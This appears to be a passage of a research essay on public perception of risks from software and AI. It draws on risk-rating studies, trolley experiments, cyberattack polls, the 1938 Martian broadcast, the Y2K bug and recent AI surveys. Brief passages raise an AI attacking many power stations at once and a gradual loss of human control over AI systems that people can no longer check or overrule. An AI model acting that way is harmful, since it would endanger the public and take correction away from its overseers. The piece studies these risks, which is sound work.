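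Unrelated failures rarely coincide. Suppose a region's power, water and telephone networks each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in any week. If the failures are independent, all three fail in the same week once in a million weeks. But if a tenth of each network's failures come from a flaw in shared software that always disables all three together, they all fail about once in a thousand weeks. Each network's own engineers would see no change, because its failure rate would still be 1 per cent. An AI that could attack many kinds of equipment at once would also make simultaneous failures more likely, as would a faulty update to a model that thousands of organisations relied on.

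Failures spread because services depend on one another. Telephones need electricity, and repair crews need telephones to find out where to go, so a power cut that disables the telephones can also delay repairs. Sienicki and Sienicki cite models of linked networks in which damage to one spreads to the other and back again. They caution that such models do not show how real infrastructure would behave, because operators have spare equipment and emergency procedures. But backups can also fail together, for example when two emergency radio systems use the same mast.

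Most of these harms have so far been short because people could repair what had failed. Prices recovered within minutes in the Flash Crash, power returned within six hours in Ukraine in 2015, and the disruption at the San Diego hospitals lasted four weeks. Horizon and Robodebt went on for years because the institutions responsible resisted correction, but people could still turn to courts and public inquiries. If the courts and inquiries also relied on AI systems that they could no longer check or replace, an error might last much longer.

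A permanent outcome could therefore come about with or without a sudden disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki set out the two possibilities in an equation, which in words is:

**chance of a permanent loss = (chance of a catastrophe × chance that its effects are permanent) + chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe**

A permanent loss here means extinction, irreversible collapse or lasting loss of control. It could follow a catastrophe, or people could gradually lose control without one. Nobody has good data on these risks, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If the chance of a catastrophe were 2 per cent and one in 20 catastrophes had permanent effects, the chance of permanent loss through catastrophe would be 0.1 per cent. A 0.5 per cent chance of gradually losing control would bring the total to 0.6 per cent. Spare generators and stocks of medicine would reduce only the risk from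 catastrophe. The risk of gradually losing control would depend on whether people could still overrule the systems they had put in charge, and whether they had kept the skills to run things without them.

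## Why harm without physical contact is judged differently

People often blame someone less for causing harm from a distance, but they don't necessarily fear distant or invisible hazards less, because fear and blame are separate judgements. A patient might think a hospital's dose calculator is quite likely to kill someone and still blame nobody for it, or might expect a poisoner to fail and still condemn him for trying. Psychologists have studied fear of technology mainly by asking people to rate hazards, and blame mainly by asking them to judge invented stories. The stories usually state what harm results, so researchers can't learn from the answers how likely people think such harm is in real life.

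### How people rate hazards

In the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on many qualities, and researchers look for patterns in the ratings. The method began with *How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), for which 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, judged 30 activities and technologies. Those who judged risk gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky got 20. Participants also rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine scales, including how voluntary and how new the risk was, whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people could think about it calmly or dreaded it.

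The nine scales overlap. For example, people tend to dread hazards that seem able to kill many at once, and to expect them to be fatal. Factor analysis, a statistical method, uses such overlaps to replace the nine ratings with two scores. A hazard scores high on "dread risk" if it seems catastrophic, deadly and frightening at a gut level. It scores high on "unknown risk" if it seems new, slow to take effect and poorly understood. In later work, including an influential 1987 article by Paul Slovic, dread risk also covered a lack of control, and unknown risk covered whether people could observe the harm.

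*Rating the Risks* reports that nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality. League members and students ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, members of a local club ranked it eighth, and experts thought it much less risky than any of these groups did. The experts' judgements closely followed the estimated number of deaths a year. Other people's judgements followed it only moderately, partly because they also considered the worst case. Almost 40 per cent expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous. An official safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths.

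None of the 30 items was a computer or a program. The closest were home appliances and electric power, so the original ratings are weak evidence of how people would have judged software.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The ranking of the hazards had hardly changed in 35 years (the correlation was 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order). Handguns had the highest risk score at 77, followed by nuclear power at 64. Both samples were small and probably leaned to the left, but the similarity between their rankings is still impressive given how different the groups were.

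Critics doubt that such agreement between studies means much. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that nearly all the studies share the same misleading method, so repeating them cannot validate the results. It also argues that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. Researchers usually analyse averages, which can hide how individuals respond. If half of a group dreads nuclear power and the other half does not mind it, the average will show mild dread, even though nobody in the group feels that way.

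Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, who founded the method, accepted part of this, concluding in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that there is "no universal cognitive map" of hazards. When another researcher asked people how similar various hazards were, they put nuclear power close to ordinary electric power, perhaps because both supply electricity. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) found that the dread and unknown factors held up, but that control and voluntariness formed a third factor for half of the risks it examined. The method seems to be a good guide to which hazards alarm people on average, but much less reliable for what any one person fears.

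### When an invisible source raises fear

A pedestrian can see a bus coming and step back. Nobody can see radiation, or easily tell when they are safe from it. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a guide for journalists, lists invisibility among the things that make people more afraid of a risk. But the radiation from a medical X-ray is invisible too, and most people are not very afraid of it. These are some of the average ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber collected:

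| | Nuclear power | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk (least risky item = 10) | 64 | 20 |
| Delay before harm (7 = delayed) | 4.39 | 5.74 |
| Unknown to those exposed (7 = not known) | 3.59 | 3.89 |
| Control (1 = uncontrollable) | 2.19 | 3.52 |
| Kills many at once (7 = catastrophic) | 5.97 | 2.01 |
| Dread (7 = great dread) | 5.28 | 2.49 |

Participants thought X-rays caused harm more slowly than nuclear power and were slightly less well understood by the people exposed to them, yet gave X-rays a risk score less than a third as high. So invisibility alone can't be enough to frighten people. It probably adds to fear mainly when people can also imagine a disaster they could do nothing to stop.

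Software is similarly invisible, since a patient cannot watch a program calculate a dose. The pattern of the ratings suggests that a dose calculator should worry people about as much as an X-ray machine does, because it is a familiar tool that harms one patient at a time. An AI that could attack many power stations at once is more like nuclear power. Both comparisons are guesses, since neither the dose calculator nor the AI was on the list.

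An accident can also frighten people without killing anyone. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, and researchers expected few if any later ones, but it badly damaged the American nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people treat such an accident as information about what else might go wrong, and that this information matters more when they don't understand the technology. The malware that shut down a Saudi refinery in 2017 hurt nobody, but people living near chemical plants might reasonably have found it alarming.

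### Pushing a man or pressing a switch

Researchers who study blame ask why the way a person kills should matter if the victim dies anyway. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) asked people to judge closely matched stories. Participants judged harm to be worse when it involved physical contact with the victim, and they often mentioned contact when explaining their answers.

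Contact usually comes with two other things, being near the victim and using one's own strength. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, separated them with versions of a well-known dilemma. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Joe, who is watching, can save them only by making a man fall from a footbridge onto the track, where the trolley will kill him. Joshua Greene later gave the share of people who approved of each version in the book *Moral Tribes* (2013):

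| How Joe makes the man fall | Touches him | Uses own strength on him | Is nearby | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Pushes him with a pole | No | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch on the bridge | No | No | Yes | 59% |
| Opens the trapdoor with a distant switch | No | No | No | 63% |

The most useful comparison is between the pole and the switch on the bridge. In both versions Joe stands near the man, does not touch him, and intends him to fall. The man dies and five people live. Only the pole uses the force of Joe's muscles, which Greene and colleagues call personal force, and this lowers approval from 59 to 33 per cent. Touching the man rather than using a pole changes approval by only 2 points, and moving the switch farther away changes it by 4. Some of the apparent effect of contact in the earlier study may have been due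 to personal force.

The public may not go much easier on someone who does harm through a program without actuators, even though the user applies no personal force. Joe was saving five lives, so people could easily disagree about whether he acted rightly. Nearly everyone condemns killing for money or out of spite, and whether the killer uses a switch or a pole may hardly matter to them.

The effect of personal force also depended entirely on intention. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a version in which Joe accidentally knocks the man off the bridge while trying to reach a switch. Students judged this less harshly than a deliberate push, although Joe's body supplied the force in both cases. Neither the maker of a faulty dose calculator nor the maker of a faulty robot meant to hurt anyone, so the experiments give no reason to expect more lenience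 towards the first. The experiments are more relevant to an attacker who opens a valve over the internet instead of turning it by hand.

Cushman and Young (2011) proposed that contact affects moral judgement by changing how far people see somebody as having caused or intended a harm. If so, some of the lenience towards people who act at a distance comes from a belief that they did not really cause the harm. A clear account of how a command led to an explosion might then remove much of that lenience.

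### Harm as a by-product and harm through another person

Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron reported in 2002 that people prefer indirect harm, which is a by-product of an action, to harm the action causes directly. For example, a man in the path of a bullet could pull somebody in front of him as a shield, or jump aside and let the bullet hit the person behind him. Somebody else gets shot either way, but most people think using the other person as a shield is worse.

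*Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* reports two attempts to repeat an earlier study, one with 46 students in Hong Kong and the other with 314 Americans recruited online. Both groups showed the preference for indirect harm, at just under half a standard deviation, or about two-thirds of the original 0.7. Effects often shrink when researchers repeat a study, and this one is still fairly large.

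Acting through somebody else is another way to keep one's distance from harm. Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) tested how this affects moral judgement in *Dirty work, clean hands*, using a story about a drug company with a barely profitable cancer drug. In one version the company raises the price itself, and in the other it sells the drug to a smaller company, which raises the price even more. People who read only one version judged the company less harshly if it had sold the drug. People who read both did not favour the indirect route, presumably because they could see that patients ended up paying more. The belief that the first company had less knowledge of the outcome, or less control over it, did not fully explain the milder judgements.

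Royzman and Baron's participants compared the two actions directly and still preferred the indirect one, so careful comparison does not always remove the preference. But the two studies used different kinds of indirectness. One involved jumping out of the way of a bullet, which most people would do without thinking, and the other involved a deliberate decision to sell a drug to a company that will exploit its patients.

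Paharia and colleagues found this lenience when people judged cases one at a time, which is how most people learn of real cases, through a news report or a trial. The person in the middle may also attract some of the blame. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) points out that whoever carries out a decision has intentions of their own and directly causes the result. In Panama, two of the physicists who had operated the planning program went to prison, but the managers who never had it tested did not. The court had its own legal reasons, but the outcome is what these experiments would predict.

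In Paharia's story, the intermediary is a company run by people. It is less certain that a person who delegates a harmful task to an AI agent would also be judged more leniently, because the public might see the agent either as a tool, like Joe's pole, or as something closer to an employee.

### Support for retaliation after cyberattacks

Kreps and Das (2017), in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, tested how Americans want their government to respond to a cyberattack. They gave people descriptions of attacks that differed in their consequences and in how firmly officials had identified the attacker. Support for retaliatory airstrikes was much higher when the attack had killed Americans than when it had done only economic damage. Agreement between the two main parties about who was responsible had a smaller effect, but it raised support for a wider range of responses.

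Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel television news reports of cyberattacks or conventional terrorist attacks on infrastructure. Among the cyberattacks, only the lethal ones produced strong support for a military response. Anger, rather than anxiety or a sense of threat, linked the reports to the wish to retaliate.

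*Public Opinion & Cyber-Terrorism* found that the public in three countries was as ready to call an attack terrorism when it leaked sensitive data as when it caused a physical explosion. People were reluctant to use the word if the attacker was unknown or was a group of hackers. They seem willing to condemn an attack strongly even when nobody dies, without supporting a military strike in response.

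People evidently still call for revenge after an attack without physical contact if they know it has killed someone. In these experiments, the researchers told participants about the deaths. After a real attack, most of the deaths may be detectable only in statistics, as with hospital ransomware, so the news cannot report them. The public's mild response to such attacks may therefore be due less to the lack of contact than to the lack of known victims.

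A survey that shows people a short news clip also measures their first reaction. Respondents face no consequences for supporting airstrikes in a survey, and their support might fall within a week as they think about how the other country would likely respond.

### Ratings of AI with and without a body

Researchers now apply the psychometric approach to AI. Hussain, Mata and Wulff included AI among 1,004 sources of risk in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorted a large national sample of US adults by how they weigh AI's risks against its benefits. It assumes that AI is a typical example of a hazard that seems new and hard to control, which would put it on the same side of the psychometric map of hazards as nuclear power.

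Familiarity with technology seems to reduce fear of AI. In a survey experiment with 1,800 people, *Between AI fear and digital agency* found that people comfortable with technology saw less risk in generative AI, while unfamiliarity raised fear of its power over what people believe. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) also identifies familiarity as important, along with trust and privacy, but notes a lack of systematic research on how perceptions of risk form.

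People's views of AI's benefits may also affect how risky they think it is. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which compares academic AI experts with the general public, describes a consistent pattern in earlier research in which people see useful technologies as safer. The 1978 study and its repetition found no clear link between average risk and average benefit across the 30 hazards, but these results can both be right. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which some people saw beneficial activities as safe while others saw certain activities as both very beneficial and very risky. Averaging the views of such people could show no pattern.

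No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had people rate both a robot and a program without a body on dread, control and the other standard scales. The closest is *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), a survey about situations involving a chatbot, an autonomous robot or a remotely operated robot. It measures how acceptable people would find each one, not how dangerous it seems to them.

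In *Social Robotics for Disabled Students* (2026), participants rated a bodiless agent 1.21 points less disturbing than a robot, and also less sociable and less lifelike. The students were rating something they had talked to, so "disturbing" probably meant that it made them uneasy rather than that they thought it might kill them. Somebody could find a robot creepier in conversation and still be more afraid of software, because software can be in many places at once.

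A fair comparison would have to keep the task the same. Researchers could describe a robot that injects a drug and a program that tells a nurse how much to inject, both with the same error rate. They could ask one group how much they dread the robot and another how much they dread the program, then tell both groups that a patient has died and ask who is to blame.

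## How the public judged broadcasts, computers, cyberattacks and AI

Experiments show how people react to hazards researchers describe to them, but usually not whether those reactions are right. Real cases allow a rough check when someone recorded both what people feared and what happened.

### The Martian broadcast of 1938

On 30 October 1938, CBS Radio broadcast Orson Welles's play based on the novel *The War of the Worlds*. Actors playing reporters described Martians landing near Princeton, New Jersey, and advancing on New York with heat rays. Listeners were used to this style because real news had often interrupted programmes during that autumn's war scare in Europe. The BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* (2011) quotes the headlines that followed, including "Radio Fake Scares Nation".

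The standard account of the panic comes from a 1940 book by the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril. According to Time's *Radio*, his team estimated that 6 million people heard the play, 1.7 million of them took it for news, and 1.2 million were frightened. Even by these figures, four in five listeners were not frightened. Campbell (2013), who studies media myths, adds that Cantril never estimated how many people acted on their fear.

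The audience may also have been smaller. Snopes reports that only 2 per cent of people in a ratings survey that night had tuned in. In a country of about 130 million, that suggests about 2.6 million listeners, though the survey could have missed people who joined late. Prologue Magazine, published by the US National Archives, says many people did join late, some after hearing about the "invasion" from neighbours or relatives. Many of those who were frightened checked whether it was true.

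A few people did flee. The Daily Beast's *The ‘War of the Worlds’ Panic Is a Myth* (2015), a review of a book by A. Brad Schwartz, mentions a Manhattan couple who spent their last six dollars on train tickets. If one in 1,000 of Cantril's frightened listeners had fled, 1,200 people would have done so, enough to give every newspaper a story. But the newspapers reported no deaths or serious injuries, which is hard to reconcile with a mass flight. Schwartz also found that Cantril's sample overrepresented frightened listeners.

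Historians disagree about why the newspapers exaggerated. Poynter describes Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow's argument that the newspapers wanted to discredit radio, a new competitor. Schwartz doubts this. The news agencies had combined scattered anecdotes into one national story, which may be enough to explain the exaggeration. Cantril's book was more careful than its reputation suggests. In *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (2013), Pooley and Socolow object to textbooks that cite Cantril's book as proof of radio's power over a passive audience.

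The fear that one programme could throw a nation into panic was therefore greatly exaggerated. Radio did later contribute to mass killing in Rwanda, but there a station broadcast hatred for months and militias organised the violence. Commentators in 1938 had worried more that listeners would be fooled than that they would be willing to commit violence.

### Computers in the 1970s

In 1971 Time magazine and AFIPS, a federation of American computing societies, surveyed the public about computers. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972) apparently describes the results, and its title summarises them.

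The magazine *Creative Computing* asked similar questions in 1975 and received 843 replies, which may not represent the wider public. Its *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) reported that 92 per cent of adults agreed that a person cannot escape the influence of computers, almost the same share as in 1971. More than a third felt that computers dehumanised society to some extent, and about a quarter thought they took more jobs than they created. People had become more optimistic since 1971 about most uses of computers, but not about credit data banks. Some years later, *A survey of attitudes toward computers* reported that Australians were worried about jobs, dehumanisation and the control computers could have over their lives.

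None of these reported worries was about injury. Yet between 1985 and 1987, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. The fear about jobs was exaggerated for the economy as a whole. The number of employed Americans grew by more than half between 1971 and 2000, though many typists and clerks lost their jobs.

The worry about credit data banks looks the most far-sighted. Horizon and Robodebt both harmed people through false records of what they owed. In the 1970s, people worried about such records mainly as a threat to privacy, and few could have guessed that errors in them would contribute to suicides.

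### What people expected from the year-2000 bug

Programmers had for decades written years with two digits to save storage space, so in 2000 a program might read "00" as 1900 and get an age or expiry date wrong. This error was unusual because it could affect huge numbers of unrelated systems at about the same time. Forecasts ranged from absurd bills to the loss of power and water.

Gallup (1999) put the same questions to Americans several times in the year before the date. These are some of the percentages:

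| | Dec 1998 | Mar 1999 | Aug 1999 | Dec 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard a great deal about the bug | 39 | 56 | 64 | 67 |
| Expected major problems | 34 | 21 | 11 | 7 |
| Expected major problems for themselves | 14 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Thought air traffic control likely to fail | 46 | 43 | 35 | 27 |
| Thought hospital equipment or services likely to fail | 33 | 32 | 22 | 20 |
| Had stockpiled food and water, or planned to | 26 | 39 | 36 | 42 |

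People heard more about the Y2K bug and worried less, so panic does not seem to have been spreading. A rise in stockpiling can be consistent with less worry, because tinned food is cheap and can be eaten later. The 42 per cent figure also came from a list that interviewers read out. When Gallup asked people to name their own precautions, only 20 per cent mentioned food. Just after the new year, about a quarter said they had stocked up on food or water, according to CBS News' *Poll* (2000).

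Answers about the Y2K bug depended heavily on the wording of the question. In June 1998, 48 per cent expected major problems, according to Gallup's *Most Americans Calm And Collected* (1998), but the interviewers had not offered "no problems" as an answer. Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* (2000) reports that on 28 December 1999, 37 per cent called major problems in the United States very or somewhat likely. Less than two weeks earlier, only 7 per cent had said that the bug would cause major problems. Someone who expected minor problems but would not have been surprised by major ones could honestly have predicted minor problems and also called major ones somewhat likely.

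John Koskinen, who coordinated the White House's Y2K preparations, worried more about the public than about the computers. He warned that panic buying could itself cause shortages of food, petrol or medicines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Real Y2K Bug Bite May Be Public Panic* (1999). Software could also have caused physical harm in this way, through people's reactions, even if every program had worked. However, Koskinen saw no sign of hoarding, and the share of people planning to withdraw a large amount of cash fell from 31 to 21 per cent over the year.

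### What the repairs cost and what failed

*The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999) estimates American spending on the Y2K problem at about $100 billion, or $365 per resident. Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion, but the evidence for them is poor.

*Y2K Aftermath* (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 2000) describes hundreds of computer faults after the date change, none of which caused serious disruption. A fault delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day, and emergency telephone systems had trouble in several places. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) lists other faults from around the world. Three dialysis machines stopped in Egyptian hospitals, and about 900 South Korean families lost their heating. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for a film that was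 apparently a century overdue. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

Thomas also lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries. The Senate committee mentions only minor faults in non-safety systems at seven nuclear plants, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile. In any case, a reactor should shut down when its computers may be unreliable.

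The most serious known harm to patients was the Sheffield screening error. A fifth of Americans had thought hospital equipment or services were likely to fail, but the Sheffield program kept running and gave wrong results. The public was too afraid of a breakdown, and was partly worried about the wrong kind of failure.

### Whether the repairs prevented a disaster

Martyn Thomas, who led the consultancy Deloitte's international work on the Y2K bug, argues that repairs explain much of the calm when 2000 arrived. In a 1998 test, a Swedish nuclear plant moved its computers' clocks forward, and the computers shut down the reactor. The US Coast Guard found faults that would have made ships lose steering control. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. Engineers fixed all these faults in advance, along with thousands of less dramatic errors.

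The economist John Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. Countries and small businesses that did little came through just as well, he says, so most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. One consultancy had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would come during 1999, as programs began to handle dates in 2000, and 65 per cent on or after 1 January 2000. No critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, so even with about twice as many failures expected from 1 January, Quiggin's best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero.

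The weakness in that argument is that it relies on what was reported. In surveys before the date change, more than 70 per cent of companies said the bug had already affected them, but the public had heard about almost none of these cases. The problems were evidently easy to fix, which supports Quiggin's argument, but a lack of news reports is poor evidence that nothing important failed.

Both men were defending positions they had taken before 2000. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999), a report by the computer scientist Ross Anderson, is more persuasive because he published it three weeks before anyone knew the outcome. It describes an audit of Cambridge University, whose departments run everything from hospital clinics to particle accelerators. The university had repaired or replaced some systems, but none of the faults would have seriously affected its work if everyone had ignored them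 until January. Anderson had taken the danger seriously in 1998, when he put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5 per cent, and the bug was one of his reasons for buying a secluded house with a wood stove and a well.

Forecasts about the Y2K bug were least accurate for embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and medical devices. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail. By the end of 1999, after more testing, the estimate was 0.001 per cent. Thomas quotes a figure of about 7 billion embedded systems worldwide, which would mean 140 million failures at 2 per cent and 70,000 at 0.001 per cent. Many of the scenarios in which the bug killed people depended on these chips, so the fear of physical harm rested on an estimate that was at least 2,000 times too high.

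Italy is the most disputed comparison. Quiggin uses it as an example of a rich country that made little effort and had little trouble. But Thomas quotes an estimate that Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999 alone, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. That suggests Americans could have spent less, but not that they could have spent nothing. Thomas adds that countries that started late benefited from better tools and from repairs suppliers had already made.

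The research company IDC estimated that the world had overspent by $70 billion, according to Barton, a journalist at the New Zealand Herald. This is less than a quarter of the $320 billion IDC thought the world had spent. The head of New Zealand's preparations rejected even the $70 billion estimate, saying IDC had relied on countries such as Russia and Vietnam, which depended less on computers.

The repairs to large financial and administrative systems probably prevented a lot of trouble, but much of the money spent on chips and small offices was probably unnecessary. Quiggin's explanation for the waste is convincing. Managers could face a lawsuit if they spent too little and something failed, but nobody would sue them for spending too much. Waiting to repair a system until it fails, however, works only if somebody notices the failure. People notice a frozen cash register within minutes,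 but the Sheffield program gave wrong results for months, so it needed checking in advance.

### Why successful prevention looks like a false alarm

A quiet new year was what people should have expected if the danger was small, and also if it was large and the repairs had worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody in 1999 thought the danger equally likely to be real or negligible. With thorough repairs, the chance of a quiet new year was 90 per cent if the danger was real and 99 per cent if it was negligible. Once the new year had passed quietly:

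**chance that the danger was real = (0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 48 per cent**

The calm should hardly have changed this person's mind. Calm in a country that had repaired nothing would be much better evidence. If a real danger left such a country only a 20 per cent chance of a quiet new year, then a quiet one would lower the chance that the danger was real from 50 to 17 per cent. The strength of the evidence from Italy therefore depends heavily on how much Italy did.

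Most Americans thought they knew why the Y2K bug had caused so few problems. On 2 January 2000, 63 per cent told CBS News that there were few problems because of the time and effort spent on repairs, and 32 per cent said the problems had never been serious. When YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over in January 2024, only 14 per cent called the bug a serious problem that had been "effectively managed", while 68 per cent called it an exaggerated problem that had wasted time and resources.

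New evidence can hardly explain the change, since Slate notes that no official body looked into the matter again after the Senate committee. Some of the difference comes from the wording, because YouGov's respondents could not say that the danger was exaggerated without also saying that the effort was wasted. Some respondents were only five years old in 1999. But the shift is so large that memory probably played a part. Only 32 per cent recalled being worried themselves, while 72 per cent recalled that most other people were. People seem to remember the Martian broadcast in the same way, as a panic that mainly affected others.

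Successful repairs also leave the public little to remember, because a company that finds a fault in time has no reason to announce it. Even failures often went unreported. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had described many in those countries.

### Cyberattacks

Gallup regularly reads Americans a list of possible threats to the country's vital interests over the next ten years and asks which are critical. It added cyberterrorism in 2016, when 73 per cent called it critical (Gallup, 2016). In 2023 the figure was 84 per cent, the highest of 11 threats (Younis, *In U.S., Cyberdisruption Most Critical Threat*). The development of nuclear weapons by Iran came second, at 74 per cent. In Gallup's February 2024 poll, 79 per cent called cyberterrorism critical and 71 per cent called international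 terrorism critical.

Few people could have named anyone who had died in a cyberattack, because the known toll from hospital ransomware is small and comes almost entirely from statistical estimates. International terrorists, by contrast, killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001. If people dismissed dangers that have no physical source, we would expect them to have put cyberterrorism near the bottom of the list of threats.

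The ranking does not mean that people expected mass deaths, because Gallup (2023) defined cyberterrorism as the use of computers "to cause disruption or fear in society". During the ten years covered by the 2016 question, which ended in February 2026, attackers disrupted hospitals, fuel supplies and heating, but no cyberattack is publicly known to have killed large numbers of people.

A cyberattack also has a human enemy behind it, and people may fear the enemy more than the software. Gallup's poll of 28 December 1999 offers some support for this: 61 per cent thought a terrorist attack was likely at the new year, while 37 per cent expected major computer problems. Warnings about terrorism were considered necessary by 80 per cent, and warnings about computer problems by 59 per cent. High concern about hackers therefore doesn't show that people would worry as much about a program that fails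 or acts harmfully without anyone intending it.

### AI

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. The most common reason people gave for rating AI's risks to society as high was that it would weaken human skills and relationships, which resembles the worry about dehumanisation in 1975. Jobs were another familiar concern. In a separate Pew report that year, 64 per cent of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39 per cent of AI experts.

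Gallup's polling with Bentley University found milder views. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, and most people thought it did equal amounts of harm and good. The two sets of results are compatible, because a person can expect benefits and harms to balance and still be more concerned than excited. In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC reported that most adults thought AI was developing too fast.

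A list of well-known scares will contain too many false alarms, so the Martian broadcast and the year-2000 bug do not show that these fears are excessive too. People remember those two cases because the fear and the outcome were so far apart. There is no equally famous story of a public that was calm about software and turned out to be wrong, partly because pollsters rarely ask about a danger that nobody is discussing. In 1999, for example, no pollster was asking whether an accounting program might send innocent postmasters to prison.

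Comparing levels of fear across decades is also unreliable, because a change of wording shifted the answers so much in December 1999. Repeating one question, as Gallup did before 2000, can show whether concern is rising or falling. Asking people which harms they expect can show whether they are worried about the right ones, and the results have been mixed. People were right to distrust credit records and to expect disruption from hackers, but their fears about hospitals in 2000 did not include the error that did the most harm.

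None of these AI polls asked unworried people whether they felt that way because AI has no body or because somebody could unplug it. There is some indirect evidence about the first reason. In 2025, about four in ten Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, so many people evidently don't find the lack of a body reassuring, though some may have been picturing robots. The concern about cyberterrorism also suggests that few people think an attack must have a physical source to be dangerous. It doesn't show how many people think AI could be safely unplugged, because Americans have no way to unplug a foreign hacker's computer.
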